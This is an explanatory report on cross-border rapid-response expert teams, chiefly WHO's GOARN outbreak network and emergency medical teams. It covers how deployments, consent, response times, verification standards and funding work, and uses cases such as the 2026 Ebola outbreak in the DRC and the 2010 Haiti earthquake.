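# Cross-border rapid-response expert teams for health, cyber and AI incidents

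## What a cross-border rapid-response team is

In June 2026 the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine and the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) began deploying seven specialists to help with an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). Four went to eastern DRC to work on infection control, epidemiology and communication with the public, one went to the capital, Kinshasa, and one went to the neighbouring Republic of the Congo. The seventh, a data modeller, worked remotely. According to UKHSA's *UK Public Health Rapid Support Team deploys*, they were responding to formal requests made through the World Health Organization's (WHO) outbreak response network.

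A cross-border rapid-response team is a group of experts organised in advance to help another country with an emergency within hours or days, on site or remotely. Governments, international organisations and companies supply such teams for disease outbreaks and cyberattacks. No standing international team for AI incidents is publicly known, so anyone designing one would have to start from the health and cyber teams. The requesting state is the country that asks for help and on whose territory or systems the team works. The assisting party is the state, organisation or company that supplies the experts or equipment.

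Many rapid-response teams work only inside their own country. WHO's *Global health emergency corps framework* (2025) defines them broadly, as experts from several disciplines whom a health authority can send out at short notice to strengthen surveillance, risk assessment and response work already under way. Unlike volunteers who turn up, these teams prepare in advance. CDC's *Guidance for U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Staff* (2026) warns that improvised teams often cause critical delays, and adds that no single, globally endorsed standard exists for running a team programme. The teams are popular, but evidence that they work is limited. *Ready to respond*, an article on training in Papua New Guinea, notes that little published research measures their effect on the early containment of outbreaks, although teams formed during the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016 have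 been credited with containing two outbreaks in 2017.

Rapid-response teams differ from several similar institutions. Hotline staff take calls and pass on warnings but do not travel or log in to help. An incident database keeps records for later study. Inspectors may enter the same laboratories and server rooms as a response team, but their job is to check whether the host is obeying a rule rather than to help it. Long-term aid differs mainly in how long it lasts, and the distinction is not always clear. *Twenty-four years of response* (Salmon and Effler, 2025) notes that some outbreak experts stay on for training and to strengthen the local health system.

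### The steps of a deployment

A deployment starts when someone notices a problem, such as a nurse who sees an odd cluster of deaths or an administrator who finds that files will not open. Reports go first to the national authorities and then to possible helpers abroad. Salmon and Effler write that in WHO's network, the alert can come from WHO, a member state or another health organisation. The affected country then works out with WHO which skills it lacks.

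The next stage is the request for experts. WHO's network sends a written request through an online platform to a named contact at each partner institution. The request gives the known details of the event, the expertise needed, the urgency and the expected length of the mission. The contact looks for suitable colleagues and submits an offer, and experts are selected from these offers. This stage is shorter when there is a roster, a list of vetted experts whose employers have already agreed to release them.

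The two sides also have to agree on what the team may do, who directs it, who may see the data it collects, who pays, and who is liable if something goes wrong. The experts travel or receive remote access only after this is agreed. A mission can combine remote and on-site work. During Mongolia's 2025 measles outbreak, a specialist mission on clinical care began remotely and support inside the country came afterwards, according to WHO's *GOARN timeline*.

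The work itself usually takes weeks. Experts from WHO's network typically stay for four to six weeks. Salmon and Effler report about 121,000 person-days across 3,635 experts from 2000 to 2024, which works out to about 33 days each. At the end, the team hands over its findings and unfinished tasks to local staff. The deployment closes with a review to identify problems to fix before the next one, such as a request that sat in an inbox for three days.

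In practice, the steps don't always follow this order. An institution can line up candidates while lawyers are still settling the terms, and a remote analyst can start examining public data before anyone travels.

### Who supplies the experts

Existing teams get their members in three ways. The first is to borrow them from institutions such as hospitals and universities. Partners in WHO's network, for example, keep paying the salaries of the staff they send and arrange cover for their normal duties, so they bear much of the cost of a mission abroad.

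States can also lend experts directly. Under Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO), a framework for defence cooperation among EU members, participating governments pool cyber experts for 12 months at a time, according to PESCO's *Cyber Rapid Response Teams and Mutual Assistance in Cyber Security (CRRT)*. Neighbouring states sometimes send experts without a standing pool. CGTN (2026) reported in June that Uganda had sent a team of health workers to the DRC to help contain the Ebola outbreak.

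The remaining method is to hire companies. The EU Cybersecurity Reserve contracts private firms to respond to large-scale incidents. A contract can set how fast a firm must respond, which is harder to demand from a hospital that is helping voluntarily. But the requesting state has to give a commercial firm access to its systems.

Teams do not always fit one type. The seven British specialists, for example, came from a government agency and a university, used government aid money, and offered their help through a network of institutions.

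### CSIRTs

In a cyber incident, the visiting experts' local counterpart is usually a computer security incident response team (CSIRT), the standing unit that handles cyber incidents for an organisation, a sector or a country. Some use the older name CERT (computer emergency response team), a trademark of Carnegie Mellon University. A company's or hospital's own CSIRT works directly in its employer's network. National CSIRTs mostly coordinate and analyse, because they tend to have only a limited mandate to enter the systems of the organisations they serve, according to the *Global CSIRT Maturity Framework* (2020). *Getting started with a national CSIRT* (2021), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, traces the spread of national teams to about 2005, when governments began to see that protecting their own networks was not enough. Large cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008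 strengthened the case for national teams.

For a foreign team, the national CSIRT matters most as the official point of contact, which receives alerts from abroad and can say who is in charge. *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (Dominioni and Hinkel, 2025) reports that 96% of countries in Europe have one, compared with 87% in Asia, 71% in the Americas, 59% in Africa and 43% in Oceania. One of the UN's 11 voluntary norms of responsible state behaviour deals with these teams, but it does not compel them to answer each other. The paper, which draws on interviews and surveys with national teams from 12 countries, describes distrust between governments, slow procedures for handling requests, and teams that may help only once an incident is spreading to their own users.

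### Advising and acting

A team in an advisory role analyses the incident and recommends what to do, while local staff take every action. In an operational role, the team itself acts, for example by treating patients or removing intruders from a network.

Three infectious disease doctors from Singapore served as advisers in Fiji in 2026. According to WHO's *Inside a GOARN deployment* (2026), they spent three weeks with local clinicians and laboratory staff, visited hospitals, ran workshops and helped to develop guidance on managing dengue in Pacific settings. Fiji's own doctors continued to treat patients, under that guidance. This was mostly preparation for future outbreaks, another case where emergency help is hard to separate from longer-term support. The operational counterpart in health is the emergency medical team, which WHO defines as a group of doctors, nurses and paramedics who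 give direct clinical care.

The EU's pooled cyber teams can act as advisers when they assess a network's vulnerabilities. They report the weaknesses they find, and the network's owner decides what to fix. Incident response services are operational, since the responders may have to isolate machines and shut out an attacker themselves. *EU Security Experts to Support Ukrainian Orgs in Case of Cyber-Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reported in June that Ukraine had joined the countries that can draw on such services from the EU Cybersecurity Reserve.

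Whether a team advises or acts depends more on the mission than on the team. The EU's pooled experts also carry tools for mitigating an attack, so the same people could advise in one country and act in the next. Acting requires different permission and could do more damage, because a bad command on a live hospital server takes effect at once, while a local doctor or engineer could catch a bad recommendation before it is carried out.

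### Why the affected state has to ask

Most arrangements start only when the affected state makes a request, because sovereignty lets a government decide who may work on its territory and in its public systems. Under WHO's framework, decisions about responding to a health emergency "will always rest with national authorities". *Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network deployments during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes WHO's mandate under the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on cross-border health threats, as helping affected countries only "if requested". A team may still need permission after it is invited. Ndoutabe, in *Conclusions of the African Regional GIS Summit (2019)*, describes a full-time polio response team in Africa that needed the approval and involvement of the relevant government bodies for everything it did in a country.

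Teams also need an invitation for practical reasons. Foreign experts need visas, medical licences, patient lists, laboratory samples or passwords, which local authorities control. An invitation is even more important in a cyber incident, because uninvited helpers inside a network are hard to distinguish from the attackers.

The drawback of the rule is that officials who fear embarrassment or lost trade can put off asking for help while the problem spreads to neighbouring countries, which have no say. Other countries can still analyse public data, warn each other and protect their own people and networks, but they cannot investigate at the source.

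### Response time

Speed is the whole point of such a team, so it is worth being exact about what to measure. Response time here means the time from the start of an incident to useful outside help. It is a sum of five terms:

T = detection + notification + consent + mobilisation + access

Detection runs from the start of the incident until someone recognises it. Notification is the time from then until those who could send help hear about it. Consent covers the request and the agreement on terms. Mobilisation includes offers, selection, briefing and travel. Access is the delay between arriving, or being ready to log in, and being able to do useful work. Adding these times assumes that each stage starts only when the previous one ends. If some stages overlap, the true time is shorter.

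In this invented example, a disease breaks out in a country with ten cases on day 0, and the number doubles every five days until outside help arrives. A local hospital recognises the outbreak after four days, but provincial and national officials take another ten days to tell anyone abroad. The table compares this case with two improvements, instant travel and notification within a day.

| Invented example, in days | As it happened | Instant travel | One-day notification |
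|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Notification | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Consent | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mobilisation (2 of the 3 days are travel) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Access | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| T | 20 | 18 | 11 |
| Cases when help begins | 160 | about 121 | about 46 |

Even instant travel would cut the response time by only 10%, while prompt notification would cut it by 45% and leave the team with fewer than a third as many cases.

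Other terms in this sum are sometimes longer than notification. Health officials have a similar measure, the 7-1-7 target: detect an event within seven days of its emergence, notify the public health authority within one day, and complete seven early response actions within seven more (*Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics*, a study of Cambodia). In Thailand, *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* assessed 1,435 events from January 2024 to June 2025, and half met the full target. Officials missed the notification deadline most often, in 27% of events, though it is also the tightest. In Liberia, by contrast, only 15% of the 134 events in *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* had at least one bottleneck in notification, compared with 57% in detection and 82% in early response. The Thai and Liberian studies timed each country's own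 response, so neither has a figure for consent to foreign help.

In the 2026 Ebola outbreak, much of the delay came before anyone knew what the disease was. WHO (2026) dates the first known patient's symptoms to 24 April, the alert it received to 5 May, the field investigation to 13 May and laboratory confirmation to 15 May. That is 21 days, although WHO calls it a four-week gap. The real delay was probably longer. Bhadelia (2026) argues that the virus had been spreading well before the first known case, and Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026) reports a CDC estimate that puts the first case around 1 April, which would make the delay about 44 days. The delay was partly technical. A local laboratory tested 20 samples, but all came back negative because its standard Ebola test did not detect Bundibugyo virus, the less common species behind the outbreak. The samples then had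 to go to Kinshasa.

By the time the outbreak was confirmed, there were 246 suspected cases, which Think Global Health puts at five times the number when officials announced the West African epidemic in 2014. WHO declared an international emergency the next day and was already sending experts. UKHSA announced its seven specialists on 16 June, a month after confirmation. Throughout those first weeks, fighting in Ituri, the province at the centre of the outbreak, limited where response teams could go and made it harder to move samples safely.

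## The World Health Organization's outbreak response network

Seven British specialists went to central Africa in June 2026 in response to a request sent through the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN). WHO coordinates the network, and partner institutions lend most of the experts. GOARN has been sending teams since 2000, longer than any of the cyber arrangements, so its record is useful for judging how well a system of borrowed experts works over time.

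### Why WHO founded it

WHO has been responsible for controlling the international spread of disease since its first assembly in 1948. For decades it relied on collaborating laboratories and individual experts. Other organisations, meanwhile, sent their own teams to emergencies with little coordination, according to WHO's *GOARN marks 25 years of advancing global health emergency preparedness and response* (2025). Ray Arthur of CDC, the US public health agency, helped to set up the network. According to CDC, he had seen organisations send too many people, or people without the resources to do their work. A health ministry already short of staff can lose days finding vehicles and interpreters for three foreign teams that all want to trace the same contacts.

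In April 2000 WHO brought 121 representatives of 67 institutions to Geneva. They agreed that no institution could handle a large outbreak alone and that WHO should coordinate a joint network. Six months later Ebola broke out in northern Uganda and infected more than 400 people. Arthur, then on loan to WHO, led the response with two WHO colleagues. CDC ran a field laboratory in one of the two main hospitals in Gulu, the town at the centre of the outbreak, so doctors could get diagnoses on site.

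By its 25th anniversary, the network had shifted, according to WHO, from sending large numbers of people in every field to filling only the critical gaps. Mike Ryan, one of the first responders in Gulu, returned to Uganda for another Ebola outbreak in early 2025 and found the health ministry leading the response, with WHO and the network's partners supporting it.

### Partners, committee and support team

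Only institutions can join GOARN, so an individual expert has to take part through an employer. Partners must be not-for-profit and able to help with outbreak alert and response. By 2013 the network had 153 institutions and 37 smaller networks. GOARN now counts more than 310 partners, while *Strengthening regional preparedness and surge workforce* (Salmon, 2024) gives more than 320.

A steering committee of 21 members governs the network. One member represents WHO and 20 represent partner institutions, according to *10 3 GOARN*, an October 2023 page of WHO's staff manual. The committee approves the work plan and admits new partners. In its early years it also reviewed individual missions and suggested improvements for the next ones. As missions multiplied and money became tight, it met less often and concentrated on developing the network.

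The operational support team does the network's daily work from WHO's headquarters in Geneva and its regional offices, circulating requests, sorting offers and arranging deployments. WHO therefore supplies the network's secretariat as well as much of its money, which raises the question of how independent the partners are. When outside evaluators asked the partners about this, most thought the balance between them and WHO was about right.

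### From a report to a request

WHO often first learns of an outbreak from a report that may be wrong. Under the International Health Regulations, if the report comes from a newspaper, a laboratory or another unofficial source, WHO asks the government concerned to verify it. Article 10 requires the government to reply, or at least acknowledge the request, within 24 hours. If the event could become an international emergency, WHO must offer to help assess it, and the offer can include experts to support an on-site investigation.

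WHO cannot send a team to a country without the government's consent. If the government refuses WHO's help, WHO may share what it knows with other countries if the risk is serious enough, which gives a reluctant government a reason to cooperate. When a state asks for help with its response, Article 13 of the International Health Regulations obliges WHO to provide guidance and assistance, including international teams.

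Once the affected country and WHO have agreed on the skills they need, the support team sends the request to all partners. Partners do not have access to the confidential reports that WHO shares with governments, so the request must contain enough detail for them to decide whom to offer. The support team removes candidates who do not meet the requirements, such as speaking the necessary language, and passes the rest to WHO's regional or country office. The national authorities then choose from the remaining names, so the requesting state consents to the particular person as well as to foreign help.

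### The terms of a mission

The chosen expert, who remains another organization's employee, signs a consultancy contract with WHO for one US dollar in order to be legally covered by WHO's insurance and the UN security system. Before leaving, the expert must also have a medical check-up, complete two online security courses and get travel clearance from the UN's security department. WHO's *Important information on Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) Missions* (2018) divides the costs as follows.

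| Cost | Who pays |
|---|---|
| Salary and benefits | Home institution |
| Economy-class flights and other required travel | WHO |
| Accommodation, food and local transport | WHO, through a daily allowance |
| Basic insurance during the mission | WHO |
| Normal health and accident cover | Home institution |
| Optional extra insurance | The expert |

The basic insurance is modest. Under the 2018 terms, it covered up to $50,000 in medical expenses for each accident or emergency illness, including at most $10,000 for evacuation. It covered an illness only if it was life-threatening or needed treatment within 48 hours, and only if the patient was medically unable to travel. Compensation for accidental death was about $437,000. An expert deploying to an Ebola ward would want to know what their employer's policy adds to this cover.

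In the field, experts work as members of WHO's team. The health ministry leads the response, and WHO's country representative or team leader supervises the experts. WHO's procedures take precedence over those of the experts' own institutions, and the experts need permission to publish scientific papers about the mission. This arrangement prevents the confusion of the 1990s, when each team could answer to its own headquarters.

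The mission ends with a debriefing and a written report. The incident manager, who runs the operation in the country, must clear the report before it goes to Geneva. The health ministry, WHO and the partners can normally read it, but there is no promise of wider publication. An expert who thought the operation was badly run would need the incident manager's approval to say so in the report, and outsiders would find it hard to learn of the criticism.

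### SARS and Ebola

GOARN's first large test was severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new and sometimes fatal lung disease that spread to 27 countries in 2003. GOARN sent teams to mainland China, Hong Kong, Viet Nam and Singapore in 78 deployments. The teams mainly supported national authorities, in a largely advisory role. Other experts joined virtual groups that did their own research on the unknown virus, how it spread and how to treat patients. They worked from their own institutions, so they did not need to enter the affected countries.

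Heymann and Rodier (2004) report in *Global Surveillance, National Surveillance, and SARS* that all known chains of SARS transmission had ended within four months of the first global alert. Both worked for WHO, where Heymann headed the work on communicable diseases. The result is impressive, but national authorities found and isolated most of the patients, and it is difficult to say how much longer the outbreak would have lasted without the visiting experts. Several countries also wanted teams at the same time, which created a practical difficulty.

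Ebola in West Africa put much more strain on the network. By 20 June 2014 GOARN had made 77 deployments to Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, and the Ebola outbreak was already the largest on record. The Western Pacific alone eventually supplied 54 of the experts, mostly for Sierra Leone and Liberia. The published totals do not separate advisers from those who treated patients. Job titles do little to distinguish them, because a clinician can go purely as an adviser, as the Singaporean doctors did in Fiji.

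Laboratory teams are easier to classify. During a 2005 outbreak in Angola of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, Canadian and American teams each ran a mobile laboratory, one at the centre of the outbreak and one in the capital. Their role was operational because they tested the samples themselves, and their results agreed closely. Laboratory teams can be relatively easy to accept in an operational role because they take over one well-defined task and leave decisions about patients and quarantine to local staff.

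The most recent large test is the Ebola epidemic that began in the DRC in 2026, where the British specialists had mostly advisory roles. By 17 November the country had reported more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths in eight provinces, according to WHO (2026). Given the late detection and the fighting in Ituri, this toll is not evidence that the advice was bad. It does show that good advisers guarantee little when local staff cannot reach patients to act on the advice.

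### Deployments during COVID-19

The most detailed record of GOARN deployments comes from WHO's Western Pacific region, which stretches from China to the Pacific islands. According to WHO, 72 experts carried out 89 missions in 12 countries and areas there from January 2020 to early May 2023, spending 4,558 days in the field. Papua New Guinea received 29 deployments, the Philippines 22 and China 19. The skills most in demand were epidemiology and surveillance, data management, laboratory work and infection control.

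Most experts went alone to support a single country or area. The main exceptions were two joint missions to China. The first visited Wuhan in February 2020 to learn how the country was responding to the new virus, and the second worked with Chinese scientists in early 2021 to trace its origin.

Deployments fell from 24 in the first quarter of 2020 to two in the second, when governments closed their borders. They later recovered, but travel remained difficult because visas arrived late, airlines cancelled flights and testing rules changed. Sometimes an expert who was ready to leave fell ill or tested positive. In the response-time formula, these are delays in mobilisation and access, and they occurred after the host government had asked for help.

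Missions also became longer, lasting between 8 and 139 days. The median was 36 days, compared with 27 for all deployments linked to the region from 2000 to 2024. Longer stays gave experts time to understand local conditions and win the trust of their hosts. But fewer people could leave their jobs for that long, and many senior experts were busy with the pandemic at home. Partners offered less experienced staff instead, many of whom did not meet the minimum requirements. GOARN had to send some people who had hardly worked abroad.

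Remote work could have eased the shortage, because a senior expert who cannot leave home for two months may still be able to spare an hour a day, but there was little of it. In one case, an experienced specialist remotely advised a two-person team in Micronesia and the Marshall Islands. WHO staff and their co-authors later recommended making such remote advice a regular part of deployments. Of the 47 partner institutions that answered a survey in 2022, 31 were interested in virtual missions. Remote support suits advisory work and data analysis but is less useful to a hospital that needs more staff on site.

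The record covers the experts the network sent, but leaves out unfilled requests and the number of days between a request and an expert's arrival. It is therefore good evidence that the network kept working during the pandemic, but not of how quickly it responded.

### Checking the totals

In April 2025, WHO reported that GOARN had sent more than 3,645 responders to over 175 emergencies in 114 countries since 2000. The network's internal database lists 3,635 experts, 184 operations and 118 countries, areas and territories through the end of 2024. The small differences may come from how each count treats territories and operations.

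A CDC figure is much further off. CDC credits the network with 3,500 deployments but only "over 10,000 person-days in the field", or about three days per deployment, which cannot be right for missions that normally last several weeks. By 2013 GOARN had already recorded 31,629 person-days over 1,471 deployments, or about 21 days each. The later total of about 121,000 person-days fits this pattern, so CDC's figure may be missing a zero.

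Even correct totals measure activity rather than results. A thousand person-days could mean that experts stopped an outbreak early or that they arrived late and stayed a long time. An outside evaluation commissioned by the steering committee concluded in 2011 that GOARN had been capable and effective over its first nine years, because it improved coordination in the field and got experts to where countries needed them. This is evidence that GOARN did what its founders intended, but it is not an estimate of cases or deaths prevented.

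### Dependence on lenders

GOARN cannot order a hospital or university to release staff. In July 2022, 47 of the 85 partners in WHO's South-East Asia and Western Pacific regions answered a survey about their readiness. Only 21 had ever sent staff abroad through the network. Nineteen could deploy someone immediately, and another 19 were unsure whether they could. Partners that answered are probably more active than those that didn't, so the proportion of all partners that are ready may be lower.

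WHO expects an expert's home institution to keep paying them during a mission, but only 18 of the 47 survey respondents named continued pay as one of the ways they make deployment possible. Nine arranged cover for the absent expert's work, and 14 had no such measures. Partners also complained of long internal approval procedures, contractual problems and missions that lasted too long. Slow release of experts therefore seems to be a problem, although the survey did not measure how many days it delays deployment.

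A few partners account for a large share of GOARN's deployments. Over 24 years, 64 partners took part in the 408 deployments to, from or within the Western Pacific. The five most active supplied 157 of them, or 38%, and two of those five were WHO's own regional office and GOARN's secretariat. If a partner that lends many experts has a crisis at home, the network loses a good part of its capacity at a time when it may need it.

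One solution is to employ responders permanently. In response to the West African epidemic, CDC set up its Global Rapid Response Team, which combines dedicated staff with a large roster drawn from the rest of the agency (Stehling-Ariza, Lefevre and colleagues, 2017, *Establishment of CDC Global Rapid Response Team to Ensure Global Health Security*). Dedicated staff can leave quickly and stay longer because responding to emergencies is their job, but someone has to pay them between emergencies. A roster is cheaper, and WHO staff have recommended that GOARN's partners compile their own so that they do not have to wait for volunteers after each request.

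### Experts from the affected region

Another criticism is that too many experts come from far away. The Western Pacific received 288 deployments through GOARN between 2000 and 2024, and 106 of them, or 37%, came from within the region. That share rose from 28% during SARS to 45% during COVID-19.

These percentages make the region look more self-sufficient than it is. Australia supplied 55 of the 106 experts, and another 24 were staff of WHO's regional office in Manila. A specialist from Sydney may not know Papua New Guinea's languages or health system, even if the flight there is shorter than from London. Membership is also uneven. At the end of 2024, Australia and Japan had 41 of the region's 77 partners, while Papua New Guinea had two.

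More partners in poorer countries would help with many outbreaks, since experts from neighbouring countries can often travel faster and may face fewer visa problems. They would help less in a pandemic, when all the neighbours need their experts at home. GOARN needs distant partners to lend experts in a pandemic, even if they are not the best choice for a local measles outbreak.

### The US withdrawal from WHO

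The United States gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave WHO, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. Few countries' departures could have hurt GOARN more. By about 2022, CDC had made 842 of the network's roughly 3,500 deployments, nearly a quarter and more than any organisation except WHO. In the Western Pacific, American institutions supplied 39 of the 182 experts from outside the region, more than any other country's institutions.

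Besides lending people, CDC helped develop training for rapid-response teams, tracked reports of new outbreaks and supported Go.Data, the network's software for collecting and analysing outbreak data. Other partners can take over some of this work, but they cannot quickly replace staff with years of experience in Ebola outbreaks. WHO pays for the experts' travel, allowances and basic insurance, so the loss of American contributions could limit how many people it sends, even when partners are willing to release them.

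The withdrawal does not necessarily exclude every American expert. GOARN's partners are institutions, and the 2018 conditions for joining do not require a partner's home country to belong to WHO. A university or charity in the United States could therefore remain a partner if it can find the money and is willing to take part. A federal agency such as CDC has much less freedom to depart from government policy.

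CDC can still send its own team when a country asks it directly, but it stands to lose access to countries that ask WHO for help and not the United States. Arthur considered this access one of the main benefits of membership. Separate American missions would also bring back some of the coordination problems that GOARN was founded to solve, unless the host government fits both groups into one plan.

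The deployment totals cannot yet show how much capacity GOARN has lost. CDC's figures end around 2022, and WHO's anniversary total came only three months after the United States gave notice of its withdrawal. A better measure would be the share of requests that partners fill, and how quickly, before and after January 2025.

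## Foreign medical teams and the standards they must meet

GOARN mostly lends individual experts, but after an earthquake a country may need surgeons, nurses and entire field hospitals within days. An incompetent surgical team can harm its patients, so WHO vets medical teams before a crisis, through an initiative that grew out of the Haiti earthquake of January 2010.

### Haiti in 2010

The earthquake injured about a quarter of a million people, and more foreign medical groups arrived than anyone could coordinate. WHO's *Classification and minimum standards for emergency medical teams* (2021) reports nearly 300 teams. *Improving Effective Surgical Delivery in Humanitarian Disasters* (Chu, Stokes and colleagues, 2011) counts over 600 health agencies, few of which had the experience or equipment for emergency surgery. Many offered the same care in the same area while other parts of the city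 had no emergency care.

*Foreign field hospitals after the 2010 Haiti earthquake* (Gerdin, Wladis and von Schreeb, 2012) has the best figures on timing. The researchers tried to contact every organisation that ran a foreign field hospital during the first month, and identified 44 hospitals. The first opened on the second day after the earthquake, but the number of beds did not peak until day 17, at about 3,300. Together the hospitals performed at most 12,000 major operations that month. Much of this capacity came too late for the many patients who had needed surgery within days. It was still useful because people kept arriving with infected wounds and the local health system could no longer handle difficult births.

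Médecins sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity that already worked in Haiti, treated more than 55,000 patients in ten weeks. Supplies it had stored in Panama arrived the day after the earthquake. Its inflatable hospital took longer because air traffic controllers sent cargo planes to the Dominican Republic while planes carrying journalists and dignitaries landed in the Haitian capital.

Some doctors attempted operations they were not certified to perform, according to *The framework and best practices of emergency medical teams*. Many groups left after a few weeks, and MSF's hospitals filled with their former patients, who had amputated limbs or fractures and no follow-up care. The media reported unnecessary amputations, but the agencies kept no common records, so nobody could confirm or refute the reports. *A Qualitative and Quantitative Study of the Surgical and Rehabilitation Response*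 (Redmond et al., 2011) examined injured patients six months later and also found poor records and weak links between surgery and rehabilitation.

This evidence comes mostly from practitioners' accounts, and nobody knows how many operations went wrong. Chu and her co-authors all worked for MSF, which was an obvious candidate for the coalition of experienced surgical agencies they proposed. But Gerdin and colleagues, who were university researchers, concluded that there was too little data to tell how much good the first wave of hospitals had done.

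WHO and its office for the Americas already had guidelines for foreign field hospitals when teams went to Haiti, but no one checked that the teams met them before they left home. The guidelines set two essential requirements for early deployment. A quarter of the 44 hospitals met one of them and none met both. Experts met in Havana that December to draft common standards, which WHO published in 2013. The Philippines became the first country to use them, after Typhoon Haiyan in November of that year.

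### Types and minimum capacity

The standards sort teams into types so that a health ministry knows what each team offers. The 2021 edition sets these minimums for the main types.

| Type | Daily capacity | Ready after arrival | Minimum stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mobile | 50 outpatients, at several sites | 24 hours | 2 weeks |
| 1 fixed | 100 outpatients | 24 hours | 2 weeks |
| 2 | 100 outpatients, 20 inpatient beds, 7 major or 15 minor operations | 24–36 hours | 3 weeks |
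| 3 | 100 outpatients, 40 inpatient beds, 4 intensive care beds, 15 major or 30 minor operations | 36–48 hours | 4 weeks |

Specialised teams work inside local hospitals or alongside other teams, on tasks such as burn care, rehabilitation or outbreak response. A specialised surgical team must bring one anaesthetist and at least three nurses for each surgeon.

All types must also be able to start work within 72 hours of the disaster, even if the request for help comes later. An earthquake needs no detection, but the other four stages of the response time must fit into those 72 hours. A Type 3 hospital that takes 36 to 48 hours to set up has 24 to 36 hours left for the request, the host's consent, packing and the flight. To meet the target, its team would have to start preparing before the host government accepted its offer.

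An international team must supply itself for at least 14 days and have a way to restock. It brings its own medicines, shelter, food, electricity and waste disposal. It can rely on the host for fuel, heavy trucks, oxygen refills and untreated water. However, it must carry enough drinking water to last its staff the first two or three days. In Haiti many small organisations could not support themselves and used up UN resources by asking for logistical help.

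### How WHO verifies a team

A team applies online for a particular type and assesses itself against the standards. WHO assigns a mentor, who helps the team write procedures, train staff and assemble equipment. The team then gives the mentor a complete file of evidence, including its list of trained staff. After a preliminary visit, the mentor and the team decide whether it is ready for formal verification. Reviewers from other teams make the verification visit. If they are satisfied, they recommend the team to WHO's Director-General, and WHO adds it to the directory of internationally deployable teams for five years.

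*Emergency medical teams in WHO's Western Pacific Region* (Casey, Noste and colleagues, 2025) reports that no team had failed verification by 2024. This may be because mentors hold back teams that are not ready, rather than because reviewers are lenient. Several teams have spent years in mentoring. But no one has published figures on how many teams give up, so the perfect pass rate is a poor guide to how strict the process is.

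Renewal has been slow. WHO had classified ten teams in the Western Pacific by the end of 2019, and only three of them had renewed by the end of 2024, six or seven years after they first qualified. *Emergency medical team reclassification in WHO's Western Pacific Region* (Casey, Cosico and colleagues, 2025) reports a fourth renewal. The pandemic probably explains part of the delay. Teams that had not renewed stayed on WHO's list, so a government choosing from it can't assume that WHO has inspected a team within the past five years.

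WHO's *Emergency Medical Teams* gives the latest count as 53 classified teams, 16 of them in the Western Pacific. There were 52 classified teams at the end of 2024.

### Teams from poorer countries

Every team must meet the same standards, however little money its government has. This may shut out poorer countries, and WHO's *EMT Global classified teams* gives some support for that concern. It lists the first 40 teams to qualify, between 2016 and 2023. Twenty came from WHO's European region, 12 from the Western Pacific, seven from the Americas and one from South-East Asia. None came from the Eastern Mediterranean or Africa, although 58 teams had gone to West Africa during the Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016.

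Lower standards for poorer teams would shift the risk to their patients. WHO has instead helped countries build teams for domestic use, which need only three days of supplies and which each government decides how to accredit. By November 2024, 14 Pacific island countries and areas had such teams or were forming them. When a volcanic eruption and tsunami struck Tonga in 2022, its national team deployed to the damaged Ha'apai islands on its own. Teams from some smaller or poorer countries have also met the international standard. Teams from Fiji and Barbados qualified in 2019, and three Philippine teams qualified within a week in 2024.

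National teams also have the advantage of being close. After the 2016 earthquake in Ecuador, the health ministry sent out 22 national teams within hours, and seven international teams came to assist them. A country with good teams of its own may therefore lose little by having none on WHO's international list.

Many of the new teams, however, depend on donors, who have put more than $5 million into developing teams in the Western Pacific since 2016. One donor, the US government's aid agency, stopped its support in January 2025. Casey and colleagues found that some island teams have no warehouse for their equipment, no staff to keep it ready or no quick way to release money in an emergency. Other regions are at an earlier stage. In June 2026, WHO's Eastern Mediterranean office (EMRO) brought 30 people to Cairo for a three-day workshop on building national teams (WHO EMRO, *WHO supports countries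 to strengthen emergency medical teams amid rising health emergencies*, 2026).

### What the host country decides

A team on the list still needs the affected government's permission to enter the country. WHO's *Overview of the Emergency Medical Teams* confirms that only that government can accept or reject a team. The team makes a formal offer and should travel only after the government accepts. On arrival, a reception centre at the airport or border directs the team to register and obtain permission to practise medicine.

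A coordination cell then decides where the team will work. The cell is normally part of the health ministry's emergency operations centre, and WHO can supply experts to help run it. In Nepal in 2015, the cell placed large teams at existing hospitals and in areas with many injured people. It sent smaller teams to remote villages, and these could refer serious cases back. Teams report their work on a standard form, daily at first. Cell staff also visit teams to check that they are at the assigned site and providing the services they declared. The cell can move teams if needs change.

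The system depends on the host country's health ministry hearing about a team before it leaves home. Casey and colleagues mention anecdotal reports that governments have arranged deployments through diplomats, and that the health ministry sometimes found out only after they had begun. Some teams have also provided care beyond the type for which WHO classified them. Few people document such cases because they are politically sensitive. The ministry can still refuse these teams, but it may be reluctant to send one home after a friendly government has announced it.

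### Whether verified teams do better

The largest deployment in the Western Pacific took place in Samoa in 2019, when 18 international teams helped with a measles outbreak under the health ministry's leadership. They added intensive care and ordinary beds, and supported a national vaccination campaign. Several stayed for months instead of the usual two to four weeks and had to bring in new staff and supplies from home. The response helped end the outbreak, but the foreign teams' contribution is hard to separate from that of the vaccine and Samoa's own health workers.

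The case for verification currently rests more on knowing what a team can do before it arrives than on proof that its patients do better. Casey and colleagues, some of whom work for WHO, acknowledge that data are limited on whether deployments reduce illness and deaths or help health systems recover. A fair test would compare similar patients treated by verified and unverified teams. Simple death rates could mislead, because a Type 3 hospital receives the most difficult cases from other facilities and could lose more patients even if its care were better. WHO has set up an online tracker to collect more information on deployments, but reporting to it is voluntary, according to WHO's *Strengthening Global Visibility and Coordination of EMT Deployments*.

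### The Global Health Emergency Corps and Exercise Polaris

Verification covers one team at a time, but in a pandemic many countries would need help at once. WHO launched the Global Health Emergency Corps in 2023 to coordinate that help. The Corps consists of the emergency experts already employed in each country and the networks that connect them, rather than a standing force, according to *Global Health Emergency Corps* (2025), a presentation to the International Association of National Public Health Institutes (IANPHI).

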